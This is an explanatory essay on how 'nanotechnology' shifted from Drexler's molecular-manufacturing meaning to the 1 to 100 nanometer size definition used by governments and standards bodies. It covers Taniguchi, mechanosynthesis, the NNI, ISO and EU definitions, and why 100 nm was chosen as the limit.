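# How the word "nanotechnology" changed its meaning, and why Drexler turned to "atomically precise manufacturing"

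## Where the word "nanotechnology" came from

Nanotechnology is the general name for technology at the scale of atoms and molecules. Since the 1980s, people have used the word in two partly overlapping senses. The manufacturing definition covers building products with atomic precision using molecular machines. The American engineer K. Eric Drexler made this sense widely known with his 1986 book for general readers, *Engines of Creation*. The size definition covers work on matter with features between about 1 and 100 nanometers, by any method and for any purpose, so it can include both fine powders and computer chips. By 2000, governments, scientists and companies mostly used the size definition, and by 2013 Drexler had replaced the word with "atomically precise manufacturing."

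A nanometer is a billionth of a meter. The Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that promotes Drexler's ideas, says this is the length of two to twenty atoms laid side by side, depending on the kind of atom. In *Critique of Nanotechnology*, the science journalist Simson Garfinkel (1990) gave the length as four zinc atoms. A micrometer, the unit used to measure bacteria and the microchips of the 1980s, is a thousand times longer.

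The range from 1 to 100 nanometers covers a millionfold difference in volume, because volume grows with the cube of length. Drexler (1981), in *Molecular engineering*, estimated that a cube 100 nanometers on a side could hold about 100 million atoms. At the same density, a cube one nanometer on a side would hold about a hundred. Someone working near the top of the range may therefore handle millions of atoms without controlling the position of any of them. Such work counts as nanotechnology under the size definition but not under the manufacturing definition.

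### Taniguchi's coinage, 1974

The earliest known use of the word is in *On the Basic Concept of 'Nano-Technology'*, a paper that Norio Taniguchi, a professor at the Tokyo University of Science, gave at a production engineering conference in Tokyo in 1974. The paper was about finishing, the last stage of machining, which gives a workpiece its exact surface. Taniguchi wrote that precision finishing had usually aimed at an accuracy of one micrometer, so people called it "micro-technology", and that finishing that aimed at one nanometer would accordingly be "Nano-technology." The Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction quotes his definition in its *nanotechnology* entry.

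Jun Taniguchi, who took over the laboratory that descends from Norio Taniguchi's, writes in *The 50th Anniversary of Nanotechnology* that Norio looked at the progress of machining accuracy up to 1974 and predicted that the 21st century would need accuracy of about one nanometer.

In Taniguchi's definition, one nanometer is a tolerance, the most a finished surface may deviate from the intended one. The object itself can be any size. In *From Nanotech to Zettatech* (2003), a background paper for Britain's Royal Society, Drexler remarked that the Japanese term had covered precision glass polishing, among other things. A large polished lens would qualify under Taniguchi's definition even though it has no nanometer-sized parts.

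Taniguchi went further in one sentence quoted by the Foresight Institute, where he wrote that nano-technology mainly consists of separating, consolidating and deforming materials "by one atom or one molecule." Foresight's writers think he was already looking toward atomic precision. That seems fair, since the finest possible polishing would remove one atom at a time. But he was describing ways of working a material, and he didn't mention molecular machines or products assembled from molecules there.

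Few people outside Taniguchi's field probably noticed the word, which appeared in conference proceedings that the historian Patrick McCray (2005), in *Will Small be Beautiful?*, calls obscure. Taniguchi kept using it, and edited a book on nanotechnology that came out in Japanese in 1988 and from Oxford University Press in 1996. He died in November 1999, two months before the US president announced a national nanotechnology program.

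### "Molecular engineering," 1981 to 1985

Drexler started from biology. In September 1981, while at MIT's Space Systems Laboratory, he published *Molecular engineering* in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. The paper opens with the physicist Richard Feynman's 1959 lecture on building at very small scales. Drexler told Toumey that he had come across the lecture while looking up references for the paper (*Apostolic Succession*, 2005).

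Drexler argued that chip makers worked from large to small and handled atoms in bulk, and that as their devices shrank, the graininess of matter would cause irregularities. Cells avoid this problem because they build up from molecules. The ribosome, the part of a cell that makes proteins, assembles itself from more than 50 protein molecules, even in a test tube. If engineers learned to design proteins, they could make machines that hold reactive molecules in exact positions and bond them there. They could then use those machines to build a second generation of machines from materials tougher than protein.

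Drexler argued that engineers could design proteins even though chemists in 1981 could not predict how natural ones fold, which had seemed a fatal objection. Engineers did not need to understand every protein, only to find some that fold predictably. A chain of 1,000 amino acids has some 10^1300 possible sequences. If only one in 10^700 folded in a way that a designer could foresee, there would still be 10^600 to choose from. Natural proteins did not evolve to fold in ways that chemists could easily predict, but a designer could select for that.

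The word "nanotechnology" is nowhere in this paper, as McCray, in *The Once & Future Nano King*, points out. Drexler wrote of "molecular engineering" and "molecular technology." He described the machinery of cells as a kind of "microtechnology," and the structuring of matter to complex atomic specifications as the ultimate level of microtechnology. A writer who had the prefix "nano" ready to hand would surely have used it there. (The Institute for Molecular Manufacturing later put the paper on the web as the first journal article on "molecular nanotechnology," a name that its author had not yet used.)

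By 1985, according to *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, Drexler was lecturing widely on "replicating assemblers." An assembler is a proposed molecular machine that would build structures by holding reactive molecules in place. He was still using the older term "molecular technology" on May 25, 1985, when he gave a talk titled *Molecular Technology and Cell Repair Machines* at a life extension festival at Lake Tahoe.

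At MIT, though, students took up the new word and formed a Nanotechnology Study Group in the middle of the decade. Garfinkel, an MIT student at the time, gives no year for the founding but recalled that the group's handouts had drawings of atoms arranged as gears, bearings, and memory circuits for computers a few nanometers across. Most of the members were computer scientists, and almost none were chemists. They assumed that some such device would work and wanted to discuss its effects on medicine, industry and war. The group was still active in January 1990, when its publication *The nanoTech* (1990) advertised a two-day symposium with eleven speakers, Drexler first.

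The SF Encyclopedia's *Nanotechnology* entry puts Drexler's first use of the word much earlier, saying it "seems" to date from 1976. The 1981 paper makes that hard to believe, and according to McCray, Drexler began using the word in talks and papers only some years after 1981.

### *Engines of Creation*, 1986

*Engines of Creation* appeared in the spring of 1986. In its first chapter, Drexler divides all technology into two styles. Bulk technology, from flint axes to silicon chips, handles atoms in what he calls "unruly herds," while molecular technology will handle them individually and with control. He introduces the word "nanotechnology" almost in passing. Microcircuits have parts measured in micrometers, he notes, while molecules are measured in nanometers, so the new style can be called either "nanotechnology" or "molecular technology."

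In that passage, Drexler classed the computer chip as the finest product of the *old* technology. By his reasoning, a chip with even smaller parts would still be old technology as long as its makers handled atoms in bulk. But the name he picked for the new technology refers only to size. Nothing in "nanotechnology" suggests machines or control over single atoms, so a reader who met the word without the book would naturally take it to mean very small technology.

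Drexler probably coined the word without knowing of Taniguchi's term. Nanotechnology Now's *Nanotechnology History* reports that a search after *Engines* came out turned up the Japanese use. *Notes toward a Nanotech Timeline* (2006), by the MIT historian David Kaiser, likewise says that people pointed it out later, when many already believed that *Engines* had introduced the word. The word was also easy to coin independently, since Taniguchi and Drexler each took a familiar "micro" word and swapped in the next smaller metric prefix. None of this proves that Drexler had never seen the term, but no one has produced evidence that he had.

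Drexler's own claims have been modest. In 1990 he wrote that, as far as he could tell, he had brought the word "into general use," not that he had invented it, and in 2003 he acknowledged the Japanese author without naming him. Admirers were less careful, and a dictionary of hacker slang credits him with coining the term in *Engines*.

*Engines* brought the word into general use. Drexler co-founded the Foresight Institute to coincide with the book's publication, and the institute later organized symposia and, from October 1989, research conferences. In the spring of 1988 he taught a course on nanotechnology at Stanford, which the encyclopedia entry *Kim Eric Drexler* describes as the first formal one anywhere. Novelists also began using the word. The Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction has no quotations between *Engines* and 1992, but then has several close together. Iain M. Banks, Greg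 Bear and Arthur C. Clarke all used the word in 1993, and Clarke's nanotechnology builds a structure "literally carbon atom by carbon atom." This is the manufacturing definition, which McCray writes influenced how journalists and the public understood the word for much of the 1990s.

In laboratories, however, the word had no single meaning. When Garfinkel asked around for his 1990 article in *Whole Earth Review*, he got three answers. The director of Cornell's National Nanofabrication Facility took nanotechnology to mean chip-making at ever smaller scales. Rick Danheiser, a chemist at MIT, thought the word described synthetic organic chemistry. Drexler meant his future technology of molecular machines. In a reply in the same issue, Drexler pointed out that the other two fields already had names, whereas his had no other accepted name, and he asked people to keep to what he called the original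 meaning. Garfinkel proposed capitalizing the word for Drexler's version, since microchip makers were by then using the lowercase form for their own work.

### Four terms for what can happen to a word

The word "organic" on food labels has gone through most of the changes a term can. Its *extension* is the set of things it applies to, such as particular carrots or milk. For decades, American growers used it for food raised without synthetic fertilizers and pesticides, while shops and shoppers gradually applied it to more food that seemed natural. This kind of change, which happens through many separate uses without anyone having to intend it, is called *semantic drift*.

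In 2002 a national standard from the US Department of Agriculture took effect, requiring most farms to be certified before they could sell their produce as organic. This was a *redefinition*, because a body with authority set the word's meaning. Some small farmers have since accused large food companies of *capture*, saying these companies came in for the higher prices, bent the rules to suit themselves and pushed out the people who had made the label worth having.

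Drift and redefinition are accounts of how a word's meaning changed. Capture can accompany either, but it is harder to establish because it adds claims about motive and about who lost. Planet Pailly's *Sciency Words Zettatechnology* (2019) describes the change in "nanotechnology" as semantic generalization, in which a word comes to cover more things, whether or not anyone intends it. Drexler, however, complained in a remark to *Wired*, quoted in the same post, that researchers had taken the label for their own work and then set out to "redefine it."

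In 1990 the disagreement was still a matter for magazine letters, but the stakes soon rose. In January 2000 President Clinton announced the National Nanotechnology Initiative (NNI), a federal research program that adopted the size definition. By 2004, McCray reports, US agencies were spending almost a billion dollars a year on nanotechnology research.

Richard Smalley, a chemist at Rice University, shared the 1996 Nobel Prize for the discovery of C60, a carbon molecule shaped like a soccer ball. He credited *Engines of Creation* with getting him actively interested in nanotechnology and once called himself a fan of Drexler's. By December 2003, as Toumey recounts, he was attacking Drexler's ideas in print with open contempt. Two groups were now using the same word for different things, and research money and scientific reputations depended on whose meaning prevailed. How did the size definition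 win, and did the people who gained by it take the word from those who had made it famous?

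## Nanotechnology as manufacturing with molecular machines

In the manufacturing sense, nanotechnology means using molecular machines to make atomically precise products in useful quantities. The machines hold reactive molecules in chosen positions while they bond. Drexler developed this definition in stages. In 1986 he wrote only that the new technology would handle individual atoms and molecules "with control and precision." A 1991 Foresight Institute glossary, *Some terms used in discussing nanotechnology and other anticipated technologies*, more specifically defines molecular manufacturing as manufacturing with "molecular machinery" through "positional chemical synthesis." Its entry for "nanotechnology" only refers readers to "molecular nanotechnology," which it defines as "thorough, inexpensive control of the structure of matter."

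Drexler gave the fullest statement of the idea in a 2015 interview with the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, when he was already using a later name for it. According to *A conversation with Dr. Eric Drexler, January 23, 2015* (Open Philanthropy, 2015), he described a technology that would use arrays of nanoscale devices to guide the motion of reactive molecules, turning simple, cheap chemicals into a very wide range of atomically precise products.

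Atomic precision means that the design gives every atom a place and nearly every atom ends up there. This rules out Taniguchi's polished surfaces and chips made by handling atoms in bulk. But the molecules in a chemist's aspirin are also all alike. If precision were enough, much of chemistry would be nanotechnology, which is roughly what the MIT chemist Rick Danheiser told Garfinkel in 1990. Positional control distinguishes nanotechnology from ordinary chemistry, because a machine determines where each reaction happens instead of leaving it to chance collisions in a liquid. The machines must also be molecular, so a laboratory instrument that moves atoms around doesn't count, however precise it is. Finally, the output must be large enough to matter, which rules out a single successful demonstration.

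### Mechanosynthesis

Mechanosynthesis means making chemical bonds by mechanically holding reactive molecules in chosen positions. Drexler's *Nanosystems* (1992), a technical book that grew out of his doctoral work, devotes a full chapter to it, comparing several ways of building diamond and similar materials.

In *Engines*, Drexler explained that molecular machines would solve a problem for chemists, who have no direct control over how molecules tumble in a liquid. Suppose a lumpy molecule has a hundred hydrogen atoms on its surface and a chemist wants to replace just one of them, five up and three across from a certain bump. Stirring in another chemical will seldom work, because small molecules will usually react at other sites too. A machine could do it by gripping the large molecule and bringing a small one up against the right spot.

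*Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* reprints Drexler's 1991 description of how such a machine would work. A conveyor belt carries an unfinished block to a robot arm. The arm presses the tool at its tip, which carries a few reactive atoms, against a chosen spot on the block. Two atoms jump from the tool to the block and bond to it. The arm then draws the spent tool back through a tube down its middle, a fresh tool comes up the tube, and clamps lock it in place. The arm leans to a new site several atom-widths away and repeats the cycle, about a million times a second.

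In an ordinary workshop, each part is slightly inaccurate, and these errors can add up until the product is useless. Drexler argued that this can't happen with bonds in strong, stable materials, because two atoms are either bonded or not. The remaining danger is that a bond forms in the wrong place. Everything vibrates at room temperature, and if the tip of the arm moves as far as the neighboring site, the atoms may attach there.

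Drexler's solution was to make the arm stiff by making it thick and stubby. The one he designed for *Nanosystems* is 30 nanometers wide and 100 long, with about four million atoms in 49 parts, not counting the base and controls. Nobody has built it, but *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* gives his calculated error rate as possibly one in 10^15. Drexler had written in *Engines* that the DNA-copying machinery in some cells, with proofreading, makes less than one error in 10^11 operations. By his calculation, the arm would be some ten thousand times more accurate than the best biological machinery he cited.

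Drexler's later plans for a first machine relied on a looser kind of positional control. In 2015 he described to Open Philanthropy a sort of 3D printer made of biological molecules that would work in water. Its head would move in steps of about a nanometer and uncover one reactive site on a surface, where a building block drifting in the water would then attach. He said many critics had wrongly pictured the head picking molecules up and putting them down.

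### How long a kilogram would take

Twelve grams of carbon contain about 6 x 10^23 atoms, so a kilogram contains about 5 x 10^25. A single tip that placed one atom a second would take about 1.6 x 10^18 years to build a kilogram of diamond, more than a hundred million times the age of the universe.

Even with a faster tip that placed a million atoms a second, the rate Drexler assumed, one arm would need 1.6 trillion years. Drexler made the same point in *Engines* by saying that a fly contains about a million atoms for every second since the dinosaurs were young.

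To finish the kilogram in an hour, about 1.4 x 10^16 such arms would have to work at once. If each had about ten million atoms, including its supports, together they would weigh only a little over two grams. Making them is the hard part, because no existing factory can build even one, and machines of roughly the same kind would have to build them all.

Productivity belongs in the definition because Drexler's predictions about cheap goods, medicine and weapons all depend on large output. A single perfect arm would be useful only as a scientific instrument. According to *Risks from atomically precise manufacturing*, published by the charity evaluator GiveWell in 2015, Drexler projected in *Nanosystems* that each device would perform more than a million operations a second, and that a whole system would assemble a one-kilogram object in under 10,000 seconds, or less than three hours.

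### Assemblers in 1986, factories in 1992

Drexler's two main books propose different ways to make enough machines. In *Engines*, the assemblers copy themselves. Each self-copying system, which Drexler called a replicator, would have several arms, a reader for an instruction tape, equipment for processing chemicals, and a small mechanical computer. He estimated its size at less than 150 million atoms, about 100 million of them in the computer, and then assumed a billion to be safe. If it placed a million atoms a second, it could copy itself in 1,000 seconds, about as fast as a bacterium. With the number doubling each time, one replicator would become more than 68 billion in ten hours. At that rate, it would take about 15 hours to reach the fourteen quadrillion arms needed for the kilogram of carbon, even if each replicator had only one arm.

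The book's showpiece is a rocket engine that grows in a vat taller than a person. Pumps fill the vat with a milky fluid containing assemblers, each smaller than a bacterium. A "seed" holding the plans sits on a plate at the bottom, and assemblers attach to it and to one another until they form a scaffold in the shape of the engine. Other fluids then bring in fuel and raw materials, and the assemblers build the engine from diamond and sapphire fibers. The whole process takes less than a day, and the assemblers float away when they finish.

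In *Nanosystems*, Drexler outlined a machine weighing about a kilogram that would make a one-kilogram product, some 20 centimeters across, in about an hour. Small organic molecules enter in solution, and the machine sorts them and turns them the right way round. They then pass through mills, where belts and rollers bring reactive molecules together instead of letting them float around, and each station repeats the same operation. The mills turn out blocks up to about a micrometer in size, and programmable arms join these into larger and larger pieces. The process has ten stages, and Drexler used the example of a car to show how few that is. If robots assembled the car from a thousand pieces, smaller robots assembled each piece from a thousand smaller ones, and so on down, only ten levels would separate the car from molecules.

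Factories have several advantages over free-floating assemblers. A blogger who reviewed Drexler's 2013 book in *Book Review* pointed out that a tube around a molecule limits its thermal motion better than an arm holding it at one end. The reviewer added that the order of stations on a conveyor line can encode the instructions, so the devices don't need computers, which made up most of the replicator in *Engines*. The stations can also be fast. Drexler estimated in 2015 that parts spaced a nanometer apart and moving at 10 centimeters a second would give each device about 100 million reactions a second. In *You have been 'grey gooed'*, Drexler (2004) wrote that molecular manufacturing would be simpler and more efficient without self-replicating machines. The title refers to "grey goo", the popular name for runaway replicators that consume the living world.

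Still, each book contains some of the other's ideas. *Engines* mentions replicators that resemble "factories shrunk to cellular size," with conveyor belts inside, and suggests making large objects from prefabricated blocks. *Nanosystems* includes a small free-floating assembler with about 100 moving parts and 20 million atoms, which *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* calls Drexler's "minimal assembler." Even the desktop factory could make a second factory in about an hour, provided it could make all its own parts. But its individual devices could not reproduce on their own, whereas a replicator in *Engines* carried everything it needed to copy itself except raw materials and energy.

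People understandably mixed the two up, because Drexler used the word "assembler" for both, first for a device that might float in a vat and by 1991 for an arm beside a factory conveyor. According to the blogger, the public kept the picture of tiny robots because *Engines* is much easier to read than *Nanosystems*. The reviewer also complained that Drexler never admitted in the 2013 book that he had spread this picture himself.

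The books also had different standards of proof. Drexler told Open Philanthropy that *Engines* tried to estimate the limits of future manufacturing, while *Nanosystems* argued more cautiously for a narrower range of materials and products. Supporters therefore claimed too much if they cited the calculations in *Nanosystems* to defend everything in *Engines*. Critics could make the opposite mistake by treating an objection to the tiny robots in *Engines* as a refutation of the factories in *Nanosystems*.

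Drexler complained that some critics, including Smalley, attacked the idea of an assembler that could make literally anything. His complaint is partly fair. He used "universal assembler" as a section heading in *Engines*, but wrote elsewhere in the book that assemblers "will not be able to build everything that could exist." However, the section under that heading also says that assemblers will let people build "almost anything that the laws of nature allow to exist," and it is understandable that a reader might remember that sentence instead.

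### Four hard cases

The ribosome, DNA origami, carbon nanotubes and IBM's xenon atoms each meet some of the conditions, but none clearly meets all four.

| Case | Atomically precise product | Positional control of reactive molecules | Molecular machines do the building | Useful output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ribosome | Yes, apart from occasional errors | Partly | Yes | Yes, in large numbers of cells |
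| DNA origami | Largely | No | No | No large products |
| Carbon nanotube | A single tube can be, a batch usually isn't | No | No | Yes |
| IBM's xenon atoms | Yes | Position only, no reaction | No | No |

The ribosome comes closest to manufacturing with molecular machines. It follows a molecular tape and joins amino acids in the order the tape specifies, and Drexler called it proof that people could program nanomachines to build complex molecules. When he wrote *Engines*, the drug company Eli Lilly was already selling human insulin, a precise product built by the molecular machines in engineered bacteria. Drexler counted such work as a first step toward assemblers, since a ribosome handles only amino acids and can add them only to the end of a chain. His assemblers would attach many kinds of molecule anywhere on a workpiece. Nanotechnology Now's *molecular manufacturing introduction* instead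 distinguishes biological systems from molecular manufacturing on the grounds that nobody engineered them, though it allows that engineered protein chemistry could be one way of doing molecular manufacturing. Whether the ribosome qualifies therefore depends on how much positional control the definition requires.

In DNA origami, researchers choose the sequences of DNA strands so that the strands stick together and fold into a planned shape. The researchers can control the result closely, but the strands come together by drifting in water, without a machine to guide them. Drexler regards self-assembly of this general kind as a way to make the first molecular machines.

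A carbon nanotube is a cylinder of carbon atoms, often about a nanometer across. Producers commonly grow nanotubes from hot gas that contains carbon, and the tubes in a batch differ in length and width. GiveWell excludes nanotubes, DNA origami and scanning tunneling microscopes from molecular manufacturing because none of them allows programmable manufacturing of large structures.

The nanotube also shows that the manufacturing definition depends on how people make a product, whatever its size. Drexler's rocket engine would be a product of nanotechnology, although he wrote that the finished engine "contains no nanomachinery." A nanotube made in a furnace would not qualify, even though it is thousands of times thinner than a hair.

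Don Eigler and Erhard Schweizer carried out the xenon experiment at IBM and published it in 1990. They used a scanning tunneling microscope, which detects single atoms by measuring the tiny current that flows between a surface and a sharp metal tip just above it. According to *30 Years of Moving Individual Atoms* (Lutz and Gross, 2020), the two men typed commands for 22 hours without a break and pulled 35 xenon atoms across a nickel surface to spell "IBM" in letters five nanometers tall. Eigler's microscope worked in a vacuum at 4 kelvin, just above absolute zero.

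Every atom ended up where the researchers wanted it, but none formed a chemical bond. Only the weak van der Waals force holds xenon to nickel, which is why the tip could move the atoms so easily. The instrument was the size of a table, although its core would fit in a palm. The researchers placed one atom every 38 minutes on average, more than two thousand times slower than the tip that would need 1.6 x 10^18 years to build a kilogram of diamond.

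Later experiments used microscope tips to break and form chemical bonds. According to Lutz and Gross, Saw-Wai Hla and coworkers used a tip in 2000 to carry out every step of an Ullmann coupling, a reaction that joins two carbon rings. Other researchers have since used voltage pulses from a tip to strip unwanted groups off a molecule, leaving a ring of 18 carbon atoms whose structure chemists had argued about for years. These experiments come closer to mechanosynthesis than the xenon letters did, but the microscope is still far from being a molecular machine, and it makes only one molecule at a time.

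### A word without a specimen

Nobody has built a system that meets all the conditions, so nothing that exists counts as "nanotechnology" in the manufacturing sense, though the word still has a meaning. Nobody has built a commercial fusion power station either, but most people would agree that one must deliver more electricity than it uses. The manufacturing definition has no such simple test, because "thorough," "inexpensive" and "a very wide range of products" are all matters of degree. Drexler's figure of a kilogram in 10,000 seconds would set a clear threshold, but he gave it as an estimate of what was possible, not as a minimum.

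The Foresight Institute tried at least once to make the goal more definite. In 1995 it helped sponsor a prize for the first major components of a molecular assembler, which required criteria for winning. But the prize was only for components, not a manufacturing system.

People who disagree about molecular manufacturing have no working process to examine, only descriptions and calculations. The Foresight glossary calls such work "exploratory engineering," the design and analysis of systems that are theoretically possible but that nobody has the tools to build. The descriptions also differ, because *Engines* and *Nanosystems* describe different machines.

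GiveWell ran into the problem when it asked five people when the technology might arrive. Drexler and Chris Phoenix, his co-author on the subject, thought a decade might be enough with substantial money and agreement on a route. The other three thought it was further off. GiveWell's staff couldn't tell how much the five really disagreed, because the concept "lacks a precise definition" and they might have been predicting different things.

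The IBM logo that Eigler and Schweizer made from xenon atoms was similarly hard to classify. The Jargon File, a dictionary of hacker slang, defines nanotechnology as a "hypothetical fabrication technology" and then says that the first unequivocal experiments took place in 1990, with the logo as its example. That claim is defensible under Drexler's 1986 wording, since Eigler and Schweizer handled individual atoms with control and precision, but wrong under the 1991 glossary, because they used no molecular machinery. There was no undisputed example of nanotechnology that could settle the question by comparison.

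## Nanotechnology as anything between 1 and 100 nanometers

Under the size definition, many existing products count as nanotechnology. The US National Science Foundation (NSF) lists carbon fiber tennis rackets, water purification systems, faster computer chips and mRNA vaccines. The definition is best known from the NNI, the US program, but British engineers were using a similar one by 1987.

### British precision engineers, 1986 to 1997

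In 1986, the year *Engines of Creation* came out, Britain's National Physical Laboratory carried out two studies for the Department of Trade and Industry. A minister later told Parliament that the studies had led to a national initiative on nanotechnology (Hansard, 1997). The laboratory and the department launched the initiative in 1986, according to the Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology's *Making it in Miniature* (1996).

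In February 1988, British ministers named nanotechnology as one of the first five areas of LINK, a program in which the government paid up to half the cost of research with industrial uses. Molecular electronics and advanced semiconductor materials were listed as separate areas (Hansard, 1988). Both would later count as nanotechnology, so the government was still using the word fairly narrowly.

Albert Franks, a physicist at the National Physical Laboratory, set out the range in a 1987 review titled *Nanotechnology*. He described a technology in which dimensions and tolerances from 0.1 to 100 nanometers play a critical role, and he included measurement as well as manufacture. Taniguchi had used the nanometer only as a tolerance. Because Franks added dimensions, a circuit part 80 nanometers long would qualify for its size, and a telescope mirror several meters wide would still qualify for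 the accuracy of its surface.

Franks's definition grew out of precision engineering, which means making things to very fine tolerances. The Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology reported that the smoothness of the best machined surfaces had improved from 100 nanometers in 1950 to one nanometer. Manufacturers used such methods for camera lenses, computer hard disks and the turbine blades of aircraft engines. In *What has nanotechnology taught us about contemporary technoscience?*, the physicist Richard Jones (2011) also describes nanotechnology before Drexler as a development of precision engineering, and thinks some people still used the word in this sense through the 1980s and 1990s. The size definition therefore goes back to Taniguchi and did not begin as a loose version of Drexler's.

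Even so, in a 1997 survey in the United Nations Industrial Development Organization's *New and Advanced Materials*, Professor P. McKeown wrote that no single definition had international acceptance. He reported that manufacturing engineers spoke of making artifacts between 0.1 and 100 nanometers in size. McKeown and his co-authors preferred a definition based on function, in which structure smaller than 100 nanometers must be "essential to obtain the required functional performance," so a product would not qualify just because it contained something that small.

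The lower limit also varied. In 1996, more than three years before the NNI, the Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology gave the usual range as 1 to 100 nanometers. But *A Map of the Nanoworld*, by Munshi, Kurian and colleagues, reports that a British expert panel used 0.2 to 100 as late as 2004. It also points out that a hydrogen atom is about 0.1 nanometers across and that lengths below one nanometer traditionally belonged to chemistry. Franks's lower limit makes sense for a tolerance, because an engineer may want a surface accurate to a single atom, but as a limit on the size of objects it would include almost every molecule chemists have made.

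### Three conditions in the American definition

The version of the American definition that the National Institutes of Health (NIH, 2000) posted in June 2000 covers research and development in the range of approximately 1 to 100 nanometers, including the creation of structures, devices and systems that have new properties "because of their small and/or intermediate size." According to the definition, these properties develop at a length scale "typically under" 100 nanometers. It also covers integrating small structures into larger systems, as long as the components are still controlled and built at the nanometer scale.

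The NNI later cut this definition to one sentence. The Foresight Institute's *A better nanotechnology definition* complained that the NNI had given up, and that the old wording, though confusing, had at least been an attempt at something more relevant than "anything 1-100 nm." The current wording, in the NNI's *About Nanotechnology*, is "the understanding and control of matter at the nanoscale," between approximately 1 and 100 nanometers, "where unique phenomena enable novel applications."

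That sentence contains three conditions: size, control and unique phenomena. Size looks the simplest, but an object has three dimensions and the NNI does not specify how many must be small. The National Research Council's *Small Wonders, Endless Frontiers* (2002) noted that makers of silicon transistors were already depositing layers about one nanometer thick, while the gate, the part that switches the current, was still as much as 180 nanometers long. Such a transistor meets the size condition in thickness and fails it in length. The US patent office settled the matter for its own purposes by requiring "at least one dimension" in the range. The physicist Charles Tahan (2006), in *Identifying Nanotechnology in Society*, thought there should be at least two, because otherwise any thin film would do. (Modern gold leaf, at roughly 100 nanometers thick, would be a borderline case.)

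This definition requires much less control than the manufacturing definition. A chemist who adjusts the temperature to set a powder's average grain size is controlling matter at the nanoscale, even though no machine positions individual atoms. In 2006, the US Food and Drug Administration had a stricter definition, quoted by Tahan, which included the ability to control or manipulate a product "on the atomic scale." Taken literally, that would exclude most of the powders and coatings that companies were selling as nanotechnology.

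The hardest condition to apply is unique phenomena. Tahan sorted the new properties of very small particles into three kinds. Some are quantum effects, which appear when a particle is so small that its size restricts the energies its electrons can have. Others arise because a small particle has a lot of surface for its volume, which makes it more reactive. The rest are biological. For instance, the blood-brain barrier often lets nanometer-sized particles through, though it is very selective about larger ones. This happens at a similar size to quantum effects in a circuit but is otherwise unrelated to them.

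Some effects that people credit to the nanoscale don't depend on it. A material whose structure repeats at regular intervals, for example, can block light of a chosen wavelength. Blocking visible light probably requires features smaller than 100 nanometers, but features about a centimeter across can block microwaves. Tahan argued that the physics is the same at both sizes, so a patent application for the small version should go to an expert in optics.

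The word "where" in "where unique phenomena enable novel applications" is also ambiguous. It can restrict the definition to work that uses such phenomena, or it can introduce a remark about why people are interested in the range, in which case all controlled work between 1 and 100 nanometers counts. Craig Barrett, then Intel's chief executive, left out unique phenomena in a 2004 newspaper interview that Tahan quotes, saying the formal definition was anything below 100 nanometers. Every transistor Intel made was smaller than that, so by that definition the company's whole investment was in nanotechnology. Tahan replied that Intel was only continuing microtechnology, since its transistors didn't exploit any new phenomenon.

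### Definitions for standards and for regulation

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) states the unique phenomena condition more carefully. Its core vocabulary for the field, last revised in 2023, defines nanotechnology as applying scientific knowledge to control matter, predominantly between about 1 and 100 nanometers, to use properties that depend on size and structure. These properties must differ both from those of single atoms or molecules and from what one would expect by extrapolating from larger pieces of the same material.

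Researchers can test whether a property extrapolates from larger sizes by measuring it in a series of ever smaller pieces and checking whether the smallest depart from the trend. The ISO wording still includes the vague terms "about" and "predominantly", which are tolerable in a vocabulary meant to help laboratories, buyers and the writers of other standards understand one another, because a borderline case does little harm there.

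A regulator has to decide borderline cases, because a company needs to know whether special rules apply to the powder it sells. The European Commission therefore defined *nanomaterial* instead of nanotechnology in 2011, and revised the definition in 2022. A nanomaterial must consist of solid particles, at least half of which, by number, have one or more external dimensions between 1 and 100 nanometers. Extra provisions cover very thin fibers and plates. Particles stuck together in clumps count separately if a laboratory can identify them.

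The European definition requires neither control nor unique phenomena. It covers natural and accidental particles as well as manufactured ones, presumably because people can inhale particles whether or not anyone made them deliberately. Laboratories can also count and measure particles, but would have trouble measuring novelty.

Counting particles gives different results from weighing them. Suppose 60% of the grains in a powder are 50 nanometers across and the other 40% are 500 nanometers across. Under the Commission's definition, the powder is a nanomaterial because more than half its grains are small enough. But each large grain has a thousand times the volume of a small one, so the small grains make up only about 0.15% of the weight. If the Commission had set its threshold at half the weight, the powder would have fallen far short.

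Tahan also wanted a separate definition for judging risk. It would cover only particles with at least two dimensions "typically under 10 nm" and new properties due to their size, along with materials containing such particles. His upper limit was a tenth of the usual 100 nm. Scientists could then keep using the word "nanotechnology" as loosely as they liked.

### Why 100?

An abrupt change in materials at 100 nanometers would be enough to justify the limit. Surface effects are a good place to look for such a change, because surface atoms have fewer neighbors than interior atoms and usually react more easily. A gold atom is about a third of a nanometer across, according to the NNI's *What is Nanotechnology?*, so a surface layer 0.3 nanometers thick is roughly one atom deep.

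If a round particle is *d* nanometers in diameter and its surface layer is 0.3 nanometers thick, the core inside that layer is *d* − 0.6 nanometers in diameter. The layer therefore makes up 1 − ((*d* − 0.6)/*d*)³ of the particle's volume.

| Diameter of particle (nanometers) | Share of volume in the surface layer |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.2% |
| 200 | 0.9% |
| 100 | 2% |
| 50 | 4% |
| 10 | 17% |
| 3 | 49% |

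The share of a particle's material that lies at its surface roughly doubles as the particle shrinks from 200 to 100 nanometers and doubles again from 100 to 50, with no jump at 100. A particle 101 nanometers across is practically the same as one of 99, but only the smaller one falls inside the range. A limit nearer 10 would be easier to defend if the aim were to pick out particles in which the surface makes up a large part of the material.

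Quantum effects point to a lower limit too. Tahan put their onset in silicon at around 10 nanometers, but the size varies with the material and the temperature. Heat blurs the energy levels of electrons, so cooling a material can reveal the same kind of effect as shrinking it. So no single length could mark the start of quantum behavior for all materials under all conditions.

The state of chipmaking around 2000 may also help explain the 100-nanometer limit, though it can't be the origin, since Franks was already using that limit in 1987. Wang, in *Semiconductor Manufacturing Handbook*, describes an industry roadmap full of the phrase "no known solution" for the years after 2006 and for features of 100 nanometers or smaller. To people planning research then, 100 nanometers may well have looked like the edge of existing technology. But by 2004, according to Barrett, every transistor Intel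 made was below 100 nanometers.

The resolution of optical microscopes doesn't explain the 100-nanometer limit either. Munshi and colleagues describe nanotechnology as making things with structures too small for optical microscopes to show. An ordinary optical microscope can separate details down to about half a wavelength of light, and UNIDO gives the wavelengths of visible light as roughly 400 to 650 nanometers. That definition would therefore put the upper limit at 200 nanometers or more.

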